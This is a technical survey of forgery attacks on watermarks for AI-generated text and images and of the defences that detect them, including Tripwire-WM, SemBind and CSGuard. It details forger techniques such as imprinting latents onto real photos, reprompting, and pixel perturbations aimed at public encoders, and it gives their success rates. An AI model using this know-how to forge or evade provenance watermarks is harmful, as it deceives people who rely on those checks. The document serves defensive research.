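Honest users edit chatbot text, so the test must not flag a text as a forgery just because it was edited. Gloaguen and colleagues inserted human writing into genuine watermarked texts, up to 20% of 500 tokens, and separately rewrote genuine texts with a paraphrasing model. The false-alarm rate stayed at the intended level in both experiments.

This tolerance also protects a forger who reverses the meaning of a genuine response with a small edit. The provider's model still chose nearly all the tokens with the key, so the correlation hardly changes. Gloaguen and colleagues leave such edits outside the test's scope, noting that mixing human and machine text is a normal use of chatbots and that it is hard to say where editing ends and forgery begins.

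The test also isn't designed for forgers who query the provider's model for every token they write. They can find out the colours they need as they go, even for unfamiliar phrases. Each forged text takes many queries, and some of these attacks also need access to the detector. A forger with a stolen key can also work out every colour. Gloaguen and colleagues also exclude Unigram, which uses the same green list everywhere, because an earlier attack can forge it perfectly.

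### Measuring drift in an image's initial latent

For images, the provider can look for errors in the copied initial latent. A forger who inverts a watermarked image and generates a new one from the recovered latent introduces errors at both steps. Lee and colleagues propose two measures of how much the latent recovered from a suspicious image differs from the original.

G-Cos is the cosine similarity between the two latents, treated as vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Lee and colleagues compare only directions because random latents with thousands of dimensions all have nearly the same length.

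L-SPD looks for local changes. It divides each latent into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes a covariance matrix for every patch, which records how the numbers in the patch vary together. For a patch with matrix P in the original and Q in the recovered latent, the distance is

d(P, Q) = √( Σ (ln λᵢ)² ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of P⁻¹Q. If the matrices are equal, every eigenvalue is 1 and the distance is zero. L-SPD is the average of the five largest patch distances.

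Both measures need the original latent. Lee and colleagues assume a provider cannot store features of every image it generates, so it would have to recompute the latent from the key and whatever the watermark encodes.

Lee and colleagues prove that forged and genuine latents become almost perfectly separable as the latents get longer. The proof assumes that the provider recovers genuine latents with almost no error. In their own measurements, the mean squared error for genuine Tree-Ring images was between 0.25 and 0.57, depending on the model, when the latent has a variance of 1. They acknowledge that the two groups can overlap in practice, especially if the forger's model is close to the provider's or someone has heavily processed a genuine image.

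### Results from the developers

Lee and colleagues tested the measures on six watermarks, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 as forgers' models against five providers' models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random forgery looks more suspicious than a random genuine image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

When the forger's model differed from the provider's, most scores were above 0.99. When both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, G-Cos scored 0.955 to 0.983 on reprompting forgeries and L-SPD scored 0.929 to 0.968. For the PRC watermark with matching models, G-Cos scored 0.977 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, while L-SPD scored 0.951 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but only 0.700 on Stable Diffusion 3.

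A test with an AUC of 0.977 can still miss many forgeries, because a provider has to choose a threshold that few genuine images cross. If the scores for genuine and forged images followed bell curves of equal width, their centres would be about 2.8 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 0.5% of genuine images would then catch only about 60% of the forgeries.

*PGID* (2026) needs no original latent. It is based on the idea that small changes moved a forged picture from the unwatermarked region of the latent space into the watermarked one, and that a correction can move it back. The method pushes the latent away from the path it followed during inversion, then denoises it again with the diffusion model. The forgery version, PGID-F, flags the image if the watermark disappears after this correction. Wang and colleagues test it against imprinting on four watermarks.

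### An independent comparison

Wang and colleagues compared all three detectors in a single experiment. Their paper proposes a competing defence, Tripwire-WM, which ties the watermark to what the image shows, so they had an interest in finding weaknesses in the detectors. However, they helped G-Cos and L-SPD by letting the provider rebuild the original latent from the key, which the underlying watermarks do not normally allow. They set the thresholds so that each measure accepted 99.5% of unaltered genuine images.

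The table gives the share of images that each detector flagged as forged, for the PRC watermark and MS-COCO captions, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the provider's model.

| Images tested | G-Cos | L-SPD | PGID-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, unaltered | 0.7% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Genuine, blurred | 96.8% | 0.2% | 82.9% |
| Genuine, regenerated by another diffusion model | 84.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Reprompting forgeries, provider's model | 24.0% | 13.7% | 39.7% |
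| Reprompting forgeries, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.5% | 1.5% | 22.2% |
| Imprinting forgeries, provider's model | 3.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Imprinting forgeries, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with a second watermark, Gaussian Shading++, and a second set of prompts. Across all four combinations, G-Cos and L-SPD flagged at most 34% of reprompting forgeries made with the provider's model, and PGID-F flagged at most 46%.

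G-Cos flagged most forgeries made with the older model, as Lee and colleagues' analysis of mismatched models predicts. But it also flagged 96% to 98% of blurred genuine images. Blurring makes inversion less accurate, so the latent recovered from a blurred genuine image can be further from the original than one recovered from a forgery. Changing the threshold can't solve this, because a threshold loose enough to accept blurred images would also accept nearly all the forgeries made with the provider's model.

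By contrast, L-SPD rarely flagged genuine images, even after processing, but it also missed almost all imprinting forgeries. It did worse when the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5 than when the forger used the provider's model, although a mismatch between the two models should make forgeries easier to spot. Lee and colleagues had not tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a forger's model.

Lee and colleagues examined genuine images after 14 kinds of processing. Similarity to the original latent stayed high in most cases but varied more after some kinds of noise and degradation. They showed how the similarity values were distributed but did not report how many genuine images a fixed threshold would wrongly flag, which is the number a provider needs.

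The PGID-F results depend on the strength of the correction. Wang and colleagues used the weakest one that still had an effect, to flag as few genuine images as possible. A stronger correction might catch more forgeries, but even the weak one flagged 6% to 7% of unaltered genuine images with the PRC watermark, which would be too many for a provider that checks thousands of images a day.

### Forgers who know about the test

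A provider can measure a test's false-alarm rate by generating as much genuine content as it needs, but it can't measure the detection rate this way because the forger decides what a forgery looks like. A 1% false-alarm rate on genuine text therefore still holds when a new attack appears, but the detection rates in the tables apply only to the attacks the researchers ran. Gloaguen and colleagues say their test has no theoretical guarantee of catching forgeries. They suspect that a forger who learns the green lists adaptively could avoid leaving the pattern, and they leave such attacks to future work.

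The pattern does constrain a text forger. Suppose the forger's tokens are green 60% of the time after familiar phrases and 25% of the time (chance level) after unfamiliar ones. The forger could remove the difference by choosing tokens at random after familiar phrases too, but that would also remove the watermark.

A more promising method for the forger is to avoid unfamiliar phrases. There are usually several plausible next tokens when generating text with an open model, and the forger could prefer those that lead to phrases it has seen in the provider's outputs. It could also ask the provider's model many questions on the subject of the planned forgery, so that phrases rare in general web text become common in its data. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a provider could match its reference collection to the topic of the suspicious text, which would partly counter this.

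As with the exactly-one rule, the forger could practise on an open model with their own key. Gloaguen and colleagues published their code, so the forger could run the same test as the provider and adjust the attack until the forgeries pass. The forger also controls the opening 25 tokens that the provider uses to generate its comparison text. Using these tokens in place of the original prompt lowered detection by at most five percentage points, but Gloaguen and colleagues claim this only for openings that nobody chose to mislead the test.

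Forgery methods have also changed since 2024. The reinforcement-learning attack by Huang and colleagues may still leave green tokens concentrated in common phrases, but the results for averaging and distillation cannot show whether it does.

Lee and colleagues considered one adaptive attack on images, which they call Reforge. The forger first removes the watermark from a genuine image, then uses their own model to imprint an estimate of it again. Lee and colleagues excluded Reforge from their experiments because it takes too much computation and visibly damages the picture. They argue that their measures would still work because the two steps distort the latent even more, but they report no measurements of this.

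Reforge is also a weak test of the defence, because it isn't designed to reduce the drift that G-Cos and L-SPD measure. Ordinary imprinting already reduces this drift, because each optimisation step brings the photograph's inverted latent closer to the copied one. In Lee and colleagues' own results for Tree-Ring, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as both the attacker's and the provider's model, the AUC of G-Cos fell from 1.000 after 20 steps to 0.978 after 100, and that of L-SPD from 0.978 to 0.905. Wang and colleagues ran 150 steps, and G-Cos flagged at most 8% of the forgeries made with the provider's model.

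A forger could probably reduce the drift further. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the provider used a more accurate inversion method than the forger, but that method needs no secret information, so a forger could use it too.

Lee and colleagues consider a forger who has the provider's own model less realistic than one who has a different model. That is reasonable when a company keeps its model private, but anyone can download the Stable Diffusion models used in these tests. The computing time needed is not much protection either, because imprinting took 15 to 20 minutes per image on one graphics card, and a forger who wants to discredit a particular news photograph needs only one successful image.

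## Tying the watermark to the content it marks

A forger who copies the initial latent of a genuine image into another picture also copies a valid signal, so the signal alone is weak evidence that the picture is genuine. If the signal includes a description of the original image, the detector can compare that description with the picture it receives. A signal copied from a picture of a lighthouse into a picture of a riot would still describe a lighthouse, and the detector could find the mismatch.

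SEAL, which Arabi and others published in 2025, ties the watermark to a caption of the image. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the provider hashes the caption with a secret key and derives the initial latent from the result, patch by patch. The detector accepts an image if enough patches match its own caption of that image. Requiring more matches blocks more forgeries but also rejects more genuine images. With 12 matching patches, the original setting, the detector accepted 7.6% of reprompting forgeries and 1% of imprinting forgeries, but only 72% of genuine images after ordinary processing such as blurring and compression. With five, it accepted 86% of the processed genuine images, but also 44% of the reprompting forgeries and 32% of the imprinting ones. The forgers in these tests did not try to match the caption. SEAL also changes the distribution of the latent, so it is not undetectable.

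Two newer schemes, SemBind and Tripwire-WM, stay undetectable by combining a cryptographic watermark with an add-on defence. The watermark uses a pseudorandom code to embed its signal in the signs of the latent, as in PRC and Gaussian Shading++, and the defence uses a trained neural network to check the content.

### Reducing an image to a short code

The detector has the image but not the prompt, so it must compute a description of the content from the pixels. Both defences do this with a semantic hash, a network that gives similar strings of bits to images with similar content. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, because saving the image as a JPEG would change the hash completely.

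The network in *SemBind* starts from DINOv2, a public image encoder that turns a picture into 1,536 numbers, and converts these into 1,024 bits. Its developers generated 16 images for each of 96,041 prompts and added a distorted copy of every image. For each image i in a training batch, the first stage of training reduces the loss

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ≠ i} exp(zᵢ · z_a / τ) ].

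Here zᵢ is the network's output for image i scaled to length 1, P(i) is the set of other images from the same prompt, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the outputs for images from the same prompt point in the same direction and those for images from different prompts point in different directions. A second stage turns these directions into bits.

On 1,000 MS-COCO captions, two images generated from the same caption differed in 73 of the 1,024 bits on average, and a distorted copy differed from its original in 23. Images from different captions differed in 509, about as many as two random strings would. Images from different Stable Diffusion prompts differed in only 429 bits. *SemBind* attributes this weaker separation to an imbalance in the training prompts, 88% of which were MS-COCO captions.

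### Flipping signs to match the content

In *SemBind*, the provider first generates an unwatermarked image from the user's prompt and computes its code. To make a mask, the provider repeats the code to cover all 16,384 numbers of the latent, sets a chosen share of the positions to 0, and shuffles the result with a secret key. The provider flips the sign of the watermarked latent wherever the mask is 1, and the model then generates the released image. The detector computes the code of the image it receives, rebuilds the mask and flips the signs back before decoding.

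The mask ratio is the share of positions that the code controls. At a ratio of 0.5, a genuine image whose code differs in 7% of its bits has about 4% of its signs wrong after the detector undoes the mask, while a forgery with unrelated content has about 25% wrong. At a ratio of 1, the figures are 7% and 50%. The forgery's signs then keep no trace of the codeword, but genuine images also have more errors. *SemBind* uses 0.5 for PRC and Gaussian Shading++, so roughly three quarters of a forgery's signs are correct before any inversion errors, and some forgeries still pass.

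The mask preserves undetectability because it comes from a separately generated image, and a Gaussian number remains Gaussian if its sign is flipped independently of its value. Anyone who could recognise the masked latents could therefore recognise the unmasked ones too.

In *SemBind*'s own tests, where the forger had the provider's model, the detector accepted 25% to 27% of imprinting forgeries against PRC and 49% to 59% against Gaussian Shading++, compared with 100% without the mask. It also accepted 50% of reprompting forgeries against PRC on MS-COCO and 25% against Gaussian Shading++. Wang and colleagues reran these two reprompting tests and measured 17% and 46%. The original tests used 100 forgeries each and the reruns used 1,000, but the differences are too large to be sampling error. The forgers used different inversion methods, which may explain part of the gap, though it is not obvious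 why one rate fell and the other rose.

Editing weakens the masked watermark more than the plain one, because it disturbs the code as well as the latent. In *SemBind*'s tests on Stable Diffusion prompts, strong blurring cut detection of PRC images from 100% to 86%. Wang and colleagues found that detection fell from 84% to 60% with the same kind of blur.

*SemBind* considers two attackers who know the method. One trains a copy of the hashing network with the same data, architecture and settings but a different random starting point. Five networks trained this way disagreed on about half of their bits, so a copy gives the attacker no useful information about the provider's code. The other pastes a harmless picture over the forgery to bring its code closer to the genuine one, which worked only when the picture covered nearly all of the forgery.

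Neither attacker targets the most exposed part of the secret network, its input, which comes entirely from DINOv2, a model anyone can download. A forger could slightly change a forgery's pixels until DINOv2 gives nearly the same output for it as for the genuine source image. The secret network would then compute nearly the same code for both. *SemBind* includes no test of this attack, but Wang and colleagues tested it on their own defence, and their results suggest it would work well against SemBind.

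### Writing the description into the magnitudes

SemBind rejects a forgery by making the signal unreadable. The rejected forgery then looks like any unwatermarked picture, so the provider never learns that someone is attacking its watermark. Wang and colleagues designed Tripwire-WM to report forgeries as well as reject them. Their method leaves the signs alone and stores the description in the magnitudes, which PRC and Gaussian Shading++ draw at random and never read. The provider generates an image as follows:

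1. Encode a serial number, never used before, into the signs of the latent with PRC or Gaussian Shading++.
2. Compute 16,384 reference magnitudes and 16,384 masking bits from the serial number and a secret key.
3. Generate a draft image from these signs and magnitudes, and hash it to 128 bits.
4. Expand the hash to 16,384 bits with an error-correcting code, and add the masking bits.
5. Keep the reference magnitude wherever the result is 0, and replace it with its reflection wherever the result is 1.
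6. Generate the released image from the new latent and the same prompt.

A draft is needed because the description has to match the released image, but the provider must write it into the latent before that image exists. The latents of the draft and the released image have the same signs and share about half of their magnitudes, and the two images differ roughly as two images from one prompt do. The hashing network is trained to ignore such differences.

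The reflection swaps large and small magnitudes. If F(a) is the probability that a magnitude drawn from the usual distribution is below a, then

Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a)).

About 86.6% of magnitudes are smaller than 1.5, so the reflection of 1.5 is 0.17, the value that only 13.4% fall below. Reflecting 0.17 gives 1.5 again. If the sign at that position is negative, the latent contains −1.5 for a 0 and −0.17 for a 1.

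F(a) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is 1 − F(a), so the reflected magnitudes follow the same distribution as the originals. This holds only if the choice between a magnitude and its reflection does not depend on the magnitude. Without masking, it would depend on it, because the hash comes from a draft that the model generated from those same magnitudes. The masking bits remove this dependence because they are random and used only once.

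Inversion recovers magnitudes much less accurately than signs. The reflection is also hard to detect near the median of 0.67, where it barely changes the value (0.70 becomes 0.65). Wang and colleagues therefore add a 24-bit checksum to the hash and spread the resulting 152 bits over all 16,384 positions, about 108 per bit.

### Four possible verdicts

The detector inverts the image, reads the serial number from the signs, and recomputes the reference magnitudes and masking bits. At each position, it compares how well the recovered magnitude fits the reference and its reflection. The error-correcting decoder combines this evidence and returns either a 128-bit hash or a failure.

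The detector then hashes the image it was given and compares the two hashes. Some bits are more reliable than others, so it uses the score

S = Σ_{bits that agree} log(2(1 − pⱼ)) + Σ_{bits that differ} log(2pⱼ),

where pⱼ is how often bit j differs between a draft and its released image. For a bit that differs 5% of the time, agreement adds 0.64 and disagreement subtracts 2.30. Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of genuine images pass. At that threshold, 1.4% of comparisons between unrelated prompts also pass.

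| Verdict | What the detector found | Reported to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unwatermarked | No valid serial number in the signs | No |
| Watermarked | A serial number, and a stored hash that matches the image | No, the image is accepted |
| Forged | A serial number, and a stored hash that does not match, or magnitudes that the provider did not write | Yes |
| Unverified | A serial number, but a hash too damaged to read | No |

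A hash could be unreadable because someone heavily compressed a genuine image, or because a forger kept the signs and replaced the magnitudes to avoid an alarm. To tell these cases apart, the detector averages the reference magnitude and its reflection at each position. The average is the same whichever of the two the provider wrote, but it depends on the reference, so 1.5 gives 0.83 and 0.70 gives 0.67. The magnitudes recovered from a genuine image correlate with these averages, while new ones drawn by a forger do not. The detector reports a forgery if the correlation is less than two standard deviations above zero. The lowest value Wang and colleagues measured among genuine images with unreadable hashes was 3.7 standard deviations.

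A forgery report also includes the serial number, which tells the provider which of its images the forger copied.

The detection tests of Lee and colleagues depend on the forger copying the latent inaccurately. Tripwire-WM detects forgeries more easily when the copy is accurate, because the watermark then carries a more readable description of the original picture, which does not match the forged one. On MS-COCO with PRC, its detector flagged 94% of reprompting forgeries made with the provider's own model and 75% of those made with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Many of the older model's forgeries lost the watermark.

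### What is proved

Wang and colleagues prove that Tripwire-WM is undetectable if the underlying sign watermark is undetectable and the generator in step 2 is secure. The proof first replaces the signs with truly random ones, which an efficient attacker cannot notice because the codewords are pseudorandom. It then does the same for the reference magnitudes and masking bits, and the attacker cannot notice this either. With truly random masking bits, the encoded hash is also random and independent of the magnitudes, so the latent is exactly Gaussian.

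The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the sign watermark it relies on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the attacks on parity-check codes at practical sizes, which also weaken the undetectability of Tripwire-WM. These attacks don't affect the part that stores the hash, which would also work with a stronger code.

If the checksums of wrong decodings behave like random strings, the decoder returns an incorrect hash with probability below one in two million, which limits one source of false alarms.

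The scheme is undetectable in the cryptographic sense, but there is no proof that its detector will reject forgeries, so its resistance to forgery has to be measured. That resistance depends on the hashing network, whose weights and choice of encoders the provider keeps secret. Wang and colleagues state that this secret, unlike the watermark key, has no computational guarantee.

### Forgeries accepted in tests

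The table compares SemBind and Tripwire-WM in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The forger had the provider's own model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and did not adapt to either defence. Each figure is the share of forgeries that the detector accepted as genuine.

| Watermark and source prompts | Reprompting, SemBind | Reprompting, Tripwire-WM | Imprinting, SemBind | Imprinting, Tripwire-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
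| PRC, MS-COCO | 16.9% | 1.4% | 17% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading++, MS-COCO | 46.2% | 1.8% | 55% | 0% |
| PRC, Stable Diffusion prompts | 38.2% | 13.4% | 9% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading++, Stable Diffusion prompts | 61.4% | 11.3% | 43% | 0% |

Each imprinting figure comes from 100 forgeries, so a true acceptance rate of up to about 3% could still give a result of zero. Tripwire-WM also accepted no imprinting forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. SemBind did relatively better against forgeries made with that model, accepting 8% of reprompting forgeries with PRC and Stable Diffusion prompts, compared with 10% for Tripwire-WM.

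Tripwire-WM accepted 99.0% to 99.6% of unaltered genuine images and reported at most 1% of them as forged. Part of its advantage comes from a better hash, which combines DINOv2 with two other public encoders, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. When Wang and colleagues replaced this hash with the first 128 bits of SemBind's hash, the detector accepted 6.4% of reprompting forgeries against PRC on MS-COCO instead of 1.4%, and 7% of imprinting forgeries instead of none.

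The watermark survived editing about as well as the sign watermark alone. Wang and colleagues processed genuine images in seven ways, including JPEG compression, blurring and regeneration by another diffusion model. The detector accepted at least 85.5% of the images under every treatment and reported at most 1.0% as forged. Because they trained the hashing network on similar distortions, these figures do not show how well it handles unfamiliar ones. They also did not test the crop-and-resize edit that flipped half the signs of a PRC image in work by Francati and colleagues. The detector needs the serial number in the signs to read the hash, so it would presumably classify such an image as unwatermarked.

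### Forgers who know the method

Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of adaptive attacker. Both know the whole construction except the key and the hashing network, and neither can query the detector.

A forger can try to avoid the alarm by damaging the stored hash. The forger keeps the genuine signs but draws new magnitudes, reflects some of the magnitudes with the public formula, or redraws them all and flips a few signs. Without the correlation test, up to 95% of such forgeries were labelled unverified, a result that is not reported to the provider. With the test, at most 2.4% were, except when the forger reflected half of the magnitudes, where the figure was 13.6%. Reflection works best for the forger because it scrambles the hash but leaves the averages unchanged. None of these methods got forgeries accepted more often than ordinary ones, so they only help the forger avoid the alarm.

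The other attacker wants the detector to accept a reprompting forgery, and makes small pixel changes to it so that a public encoder gives it nearly the same output as the source image. The table shows the share of these forgeries accepted for PRC on MS-COCO, with changes to each pixel value limited to 2 or 12 out of 255. Without the pixel changes, the detector accepted 1.8% of the forgeries in this experiment.

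| What the forger attacks | Changes of up to 2/255 | Changes of up to 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| An encoder the hash does not use | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| One of the three encoders it uses | 5% to 7% | 3% to 5% |
| All three encoders | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| The hashing network itself | 82.6% | 25.2% |

Larger changes helped less because they also damaged the watermark in the signs. With a single correct encoder, the highest rate at any size of change was 9.2%.

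A forger who knows which encoders the provider uses therefore succeeds most of the time without seeing the secret weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoders must stay secret, and point out that a provider could pick from dozens of public ones or train its own. But picking three encoders out of 30 gives only 4,060 possible choices, equivalent to a 12-bit key, which is much smaller than a cryptographic key. A forger could also avoid guessing by targeting many encoders with one set of pixel changes, an attack Wang and colleagues leave to future work. SemBind's network takes its input from a single, publicly named encoder, so its position is closer to the third row of the table than the second.

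They also tried a countermeasure in which the detector adds a little noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model, and reports a forgery if the hash changes by more than eight bits. This process changed an average of two bits in the hash of a genuine image and 48 to 64 bits in that of a perturbed forgery. The check caught every forgery in the table and wrongly flagged 0.4% of unaltered genuine images. But the forgers had not designed their changes to survive it, and other researchers have defeated similar clean-up steps, so the perfect detection rate applies only to attackers who don't expect the check.

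A detector that anyone can query would be a further weakness, because an attacker could learn something about the hash from each verdict. Wang and colleagues say that a public verifier would have to limit queries.

### Copying from a picture of the same thing

The semantic hash distinguishes images only to the extent that their prompts differ. Wang and colleagues write that it can tell a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forger who keeps the same kind of scene passes the check without attacking the network.

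In the reprompting test on Stable Diffusion prompts, the detector accepted 4% of forgeries in the tenth of cases where the forger's prompt was least like the original, and 24% to 27% in the tenth where it was most similar. The test paired prompts without regard to similarity, but a real forger chooses both prompts and should expect a success rate closer to the higher figures. For example, someone who wants a compromising picture of a politician in a hotel lobby can ask the provider's model for a harmless picture of a man in a hotel lobby and reprompt from that.

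The same approach may work for imprinting, where the measured rate was zero. To discredit a real photograph of a flooded street, a forger could ask the provider for a picture of a flooded street and imprint its latent on the photograph. Wang and colleagues paired each source image with a separate MS-COCO photograph and report no test with pairs chosen to match. *SemBind* drew its photographs at random, so neither result covers a forger who first describes the photograph to the provider's model. A finer hash would help, but it would have to tolerate the differences between a draft and its released image.

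### Making inversion depend on a secret

Another way to stop a forger from reusing a watermark is to prevent them from getting an accurate copy of the latent. *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a secret matrix, and its watermark contains no description of the content.

At every step of generation, a diffusion model estimates the clean latent z that it is heading towards. Partway through, the provider computes y = Az from the current estimate. At each later step, the provider corrects the estimate so that A still gives the same result:

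z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y).

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which makes the correction as small as possible. Suppose the latent has two numbers and A adds them up. If y is 1.0 and a later estimate is (0.7, 0.5), the sum is 0.2 too high, so the provider subtracts 0.1 from each number. The real matrix fixes many weighted sums like this one. In the default setting, there are 80% as many sums as there are numbers in the latent.

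To check an image, the provider computes y from the image's own latent and applies the same corrections while inverting it. A forger without A inverts along a different path and gets a less accurate copy. In the tests, the detector recovered 96% of the watermark bits from genuine images and 70% from reprompting forgeries. It accepted 28% of the forgeries, compared with 100% for the same kind of watermark without the matrix.

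The 28% figure is imprecise. Every acceptance rate Lai and colleagues report in this comparison is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that they tested 32 forgeries and nine passed. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

Lai and colleagues also gave the forger estimates of the matrix, of varying similarity to the real one. Even at a similarity of 0.96, only 37.5% of forgeries passed, and there was no clear trend below that. A forger who has the provider's exact diffusion model is a greater threat. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that CSGuard is vulnerable to this attacker and that the distance test they add is a remedy after the fact. Tripwire-WM's reports work best against this attacker.

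The protection is stronger when the corrections start earlier. When Lai and colleagues extended them from 10% to 90% of the steps, forgery success fell from 94% to almost zero, but detection of genuine images also fell from 100% to zero. They chose 40%. At that setting, the detector still found the watermark in every blurred image and in more than 80% of images after median filtering or contrast changes, but strong cropping, noise or brightness changes reduced detection more. CSGuard alters the generation process, so Wang and colleagues do not count it as undetectable.

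### Signing the content

With a digital signature, security would rest on a standard hardness assumption instead of a secret hashing network, provided the signature covers the content. Wang and colleagues point out that a signature inside the message that Gaussian Shading++ carries does not prevent forgery, because it authenticates only the message, which the forger copies along with the latent.

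For text, the tokens that carry the watermark are also the content. Bileve (Zhou et al., 2024) embeds a signature of the generated tokens in the text, along with a watermark that can be detected separately. If the watermark is present but the signature fails, the detector reports the text as tampered with. Wang and colleagues describe Bileve as the closest precedent for their verdicts.

Bileve's signature would catch an attacker who inserts "not" into a response about vaccine safety, an edit that robust signatures accept by design. Knowing the scheme doesn't help the attacker without the signing key. But the signature also fails when an honest user fixes a typing error, so a failed check shows that someone changed the text, not whether the change was malicious. After an edit, Bileve can support only the weaker claim that the text came from the provider's model in some form. Its method of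 choosing tokens also changes the distribution of the output, so the watermark is not undetectable.

Images are harder to sign because compression changes nearly every pixel, which would invalidate an exact signature. MetaSeal (2026) embeds a signature that depends on the image's content, and Wang and colleagues note that this requires altering the image. Any signature meant to survive compression must cover a description of the image rather than its exact pixels. Fairoze and others produced different-looking images with matching descriptions, which shows that such a signature can be no more secure than the description it covers.

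An and others proposed a similar approach for text in 2025, deriving the watermark from a passage's meaning instead of its exact tokens. The watermark could then survive a paraphrase and still be destroyed by a reversal of meaning, but only if the network that measures meaning places "safe" and "not safe" further apart than two ways of saying "safe".

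## What each approach costs a provider

Forgery protection takes engineering work and computing time, and it causes providers' detectors to miss some genuine outputs they would otherwise recognise. Cryptographic watermarks replace the step where a model makes its random choices. Some defences added to existing watermarks leave that step unchanged, while others change it just as much.

### Replacing the source of randomness

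For images, the change is small. In Cloudflare's sample code for Stable Diffusion, a few lines set the signs of the initial latent and pass the result to the unmodified model, so the provider doesn't have to retrain it.

Detection constrains the provider more because it needs a diffusion model that can invert the image. Inversion works best with the model that made the image, so a provider that replaces its image generator should keep the old one for checking older images. If the new generator is autoregressive, it cannot carry this watermark because it has no initial latent.

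Text watermarks change the loop that picks tokens. Christ and Gunn's code steers each binary digit of a token, but the model still runs once per token, so the extra computation should be small. The signature scheme by Fairoze and colleagues needs two drafts per hidden bit on average, so while it embeds a signature, the model generates about twice as many tokens as the user sees. Running several drafts in parallel could save time but not computation.

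### Add-ons that need no redesign, and those that do

Aremu and colleagues present randomized keys as a layer that fits any existing watermark. This is nearly true for generation and detection, but the watermark must offer several keys that the detector can tell apart. It must also resist forgery from a single output, because otherwise the defence adds nothing.

The switch does not protect outputs that the provider has already released. They all carry the same key, so a forger who has collected them can still make text that triggers only that key. These forgeries pass as long as the provider keeps the old key in its detector.

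The test by Gloaguen and colleagues, which checks for green tokens clustering in common phrases, requires the least change because it does not alter how text is generated.

Defences for images usually require more of a provider. Tripwire-WM, which stores a description of each image in the latent's magnitudes, needs a watermark that puts random-looking signs in the latent and leaves the magnitudes free. Wang and colleagues built it on two such watermarks, both based on pseudorandom codes. A provider that uses Tree-Ring or stamps a mark on finished pictures would have to replace its watermark first, because neither method meets these conditions.

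SemBind and Tripwire-WM also need a trained hashing network. SemBind's was trained on about 1.5 million generated images. Generating that many images would take one graphics card about 53 days at the three seconds per image that Wang and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### Output quality

An undetectable watermark should not affect quality, and measurements on images are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues generated images from 4,998 photo captions with each of ten random seeds. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real photographs, so lower is better. It was 25.69 without a watermark, 25.66 with the PRC watermark and 25.70 with Tripwire-WM added. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, was 0.331 in all three cases.

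The evidence for text is weaker. The ratings that Fairoze and colleagues collected varied too much to rank the methods. Each response is as good with randomized keys as with one key, but the underlying green list still affects quality. Aremu and colleagues tested with a bonus of δ = 4 for green tokens, twice the value in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' main example, and a larger bonus distorts word choice more.

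### Short and predictable answers

Cryptographic text watermarks need far more text than the green list does. A green list can reliably mark a 200-token answer if the wording is not too predictable. The scheme by Fairoze and colleagues needs about 1,000 tokens for one signature, even in its most compact setting. The robust signatures of Lin and colleagues exist only as a theorem. Detecting them would take roughly 3,000 words if their blocks are as long as the existing implementation suggests.

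Better engineering can shorten these lengths only so far, because a watermark that leaves the distribution of the text unchanged cannot hide more bits than the text has entropy. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that ordinary prose has one bit of entropy per word. At that rate, the 328-bit signature in the existing implementation needs at least 328 words, even with a perfect encoding, so it cannot fit in a 200-token answer, which has about 150 words. Computer code, translations and quotations are more predictable than prose and need even more text.

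Pseudorandom codes do not have to carry a signature, but they are also hard to detect in ordinary text. The cryptanalysts could not detect the simplest version in 1,024-token responses at normal temperatures. Images do not have this problem because Stable Diffusion's initial latent contains 16,384 random numbers regardless of the prompt.

### Time to generate and to check

SemBind and Tripwire-WM both generate every image twice. On an Nvidia L40S graphics card, Wang and colleagues measured 6.0 seconds per image with Tripwire-WM and 3.0 seconds without a watermark. The hashing network took only 0.09 seconds. The second pass cannot start until the first has finished, so the user waits twice as long even if the provider adds more cards.

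In the tests, inversion took 19 seconds per image for every watermark, and reading Tripwire-WM's description added 1.2 seconds. For inversion alone, a platform checking a million images a day would need about 220 of the graphics cards used in the tests. Cloudflare's simpler inversion method takes fewer steps but is less accurate.

Text takes much less compute to check than images. Aremu and colleagues report that each additional key adds microseconds to the detection time. For Tree-Ring images, inversion takes most of the compute, but it does not depend on the key, so the provider can invert an image once and compare the result with every key.

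The main version of the test by Gloaguen and colleagues takes more computation, because the provider's model has to generate a comparison text. A provider would probably run it only on disputed texts that the watermark detector has already flagged.

### Genuine outputs that the detector loses

Aremu and colleagues measured how many genuine outputs their rule rejects. For text, it rejected none with one or two keys, 2% with three and 3% with four. For Tree-Ring, tested on 5,000 images per setting, it rejected none with one key and 1% to 2% with two to four.

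They attribute the losses to the stricter threshold that several keys require. The exactly-one rule can also reject a genuine text when a second key responds by chance. With four keys, this would happen to about 0.75% of texts if the keys' scores were independent and well calibrated. The real rate may be higher. In a separate test on 300 texts, 2.3% of texts with a different watermark set off a SelfHash detector whose threshold was meant to limit such errors to 1%. A provider can reduce this error by setting its thresholds from measured scores instead of assuming a bell curve.

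Similarly, a user who combines passages from two chatbot answers can set off two detectors without any forgery if the text is long enough. With four keys, the two answers carry different keys three times out of four. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that providers mark such cases for review instead of reporting them as forgeries.
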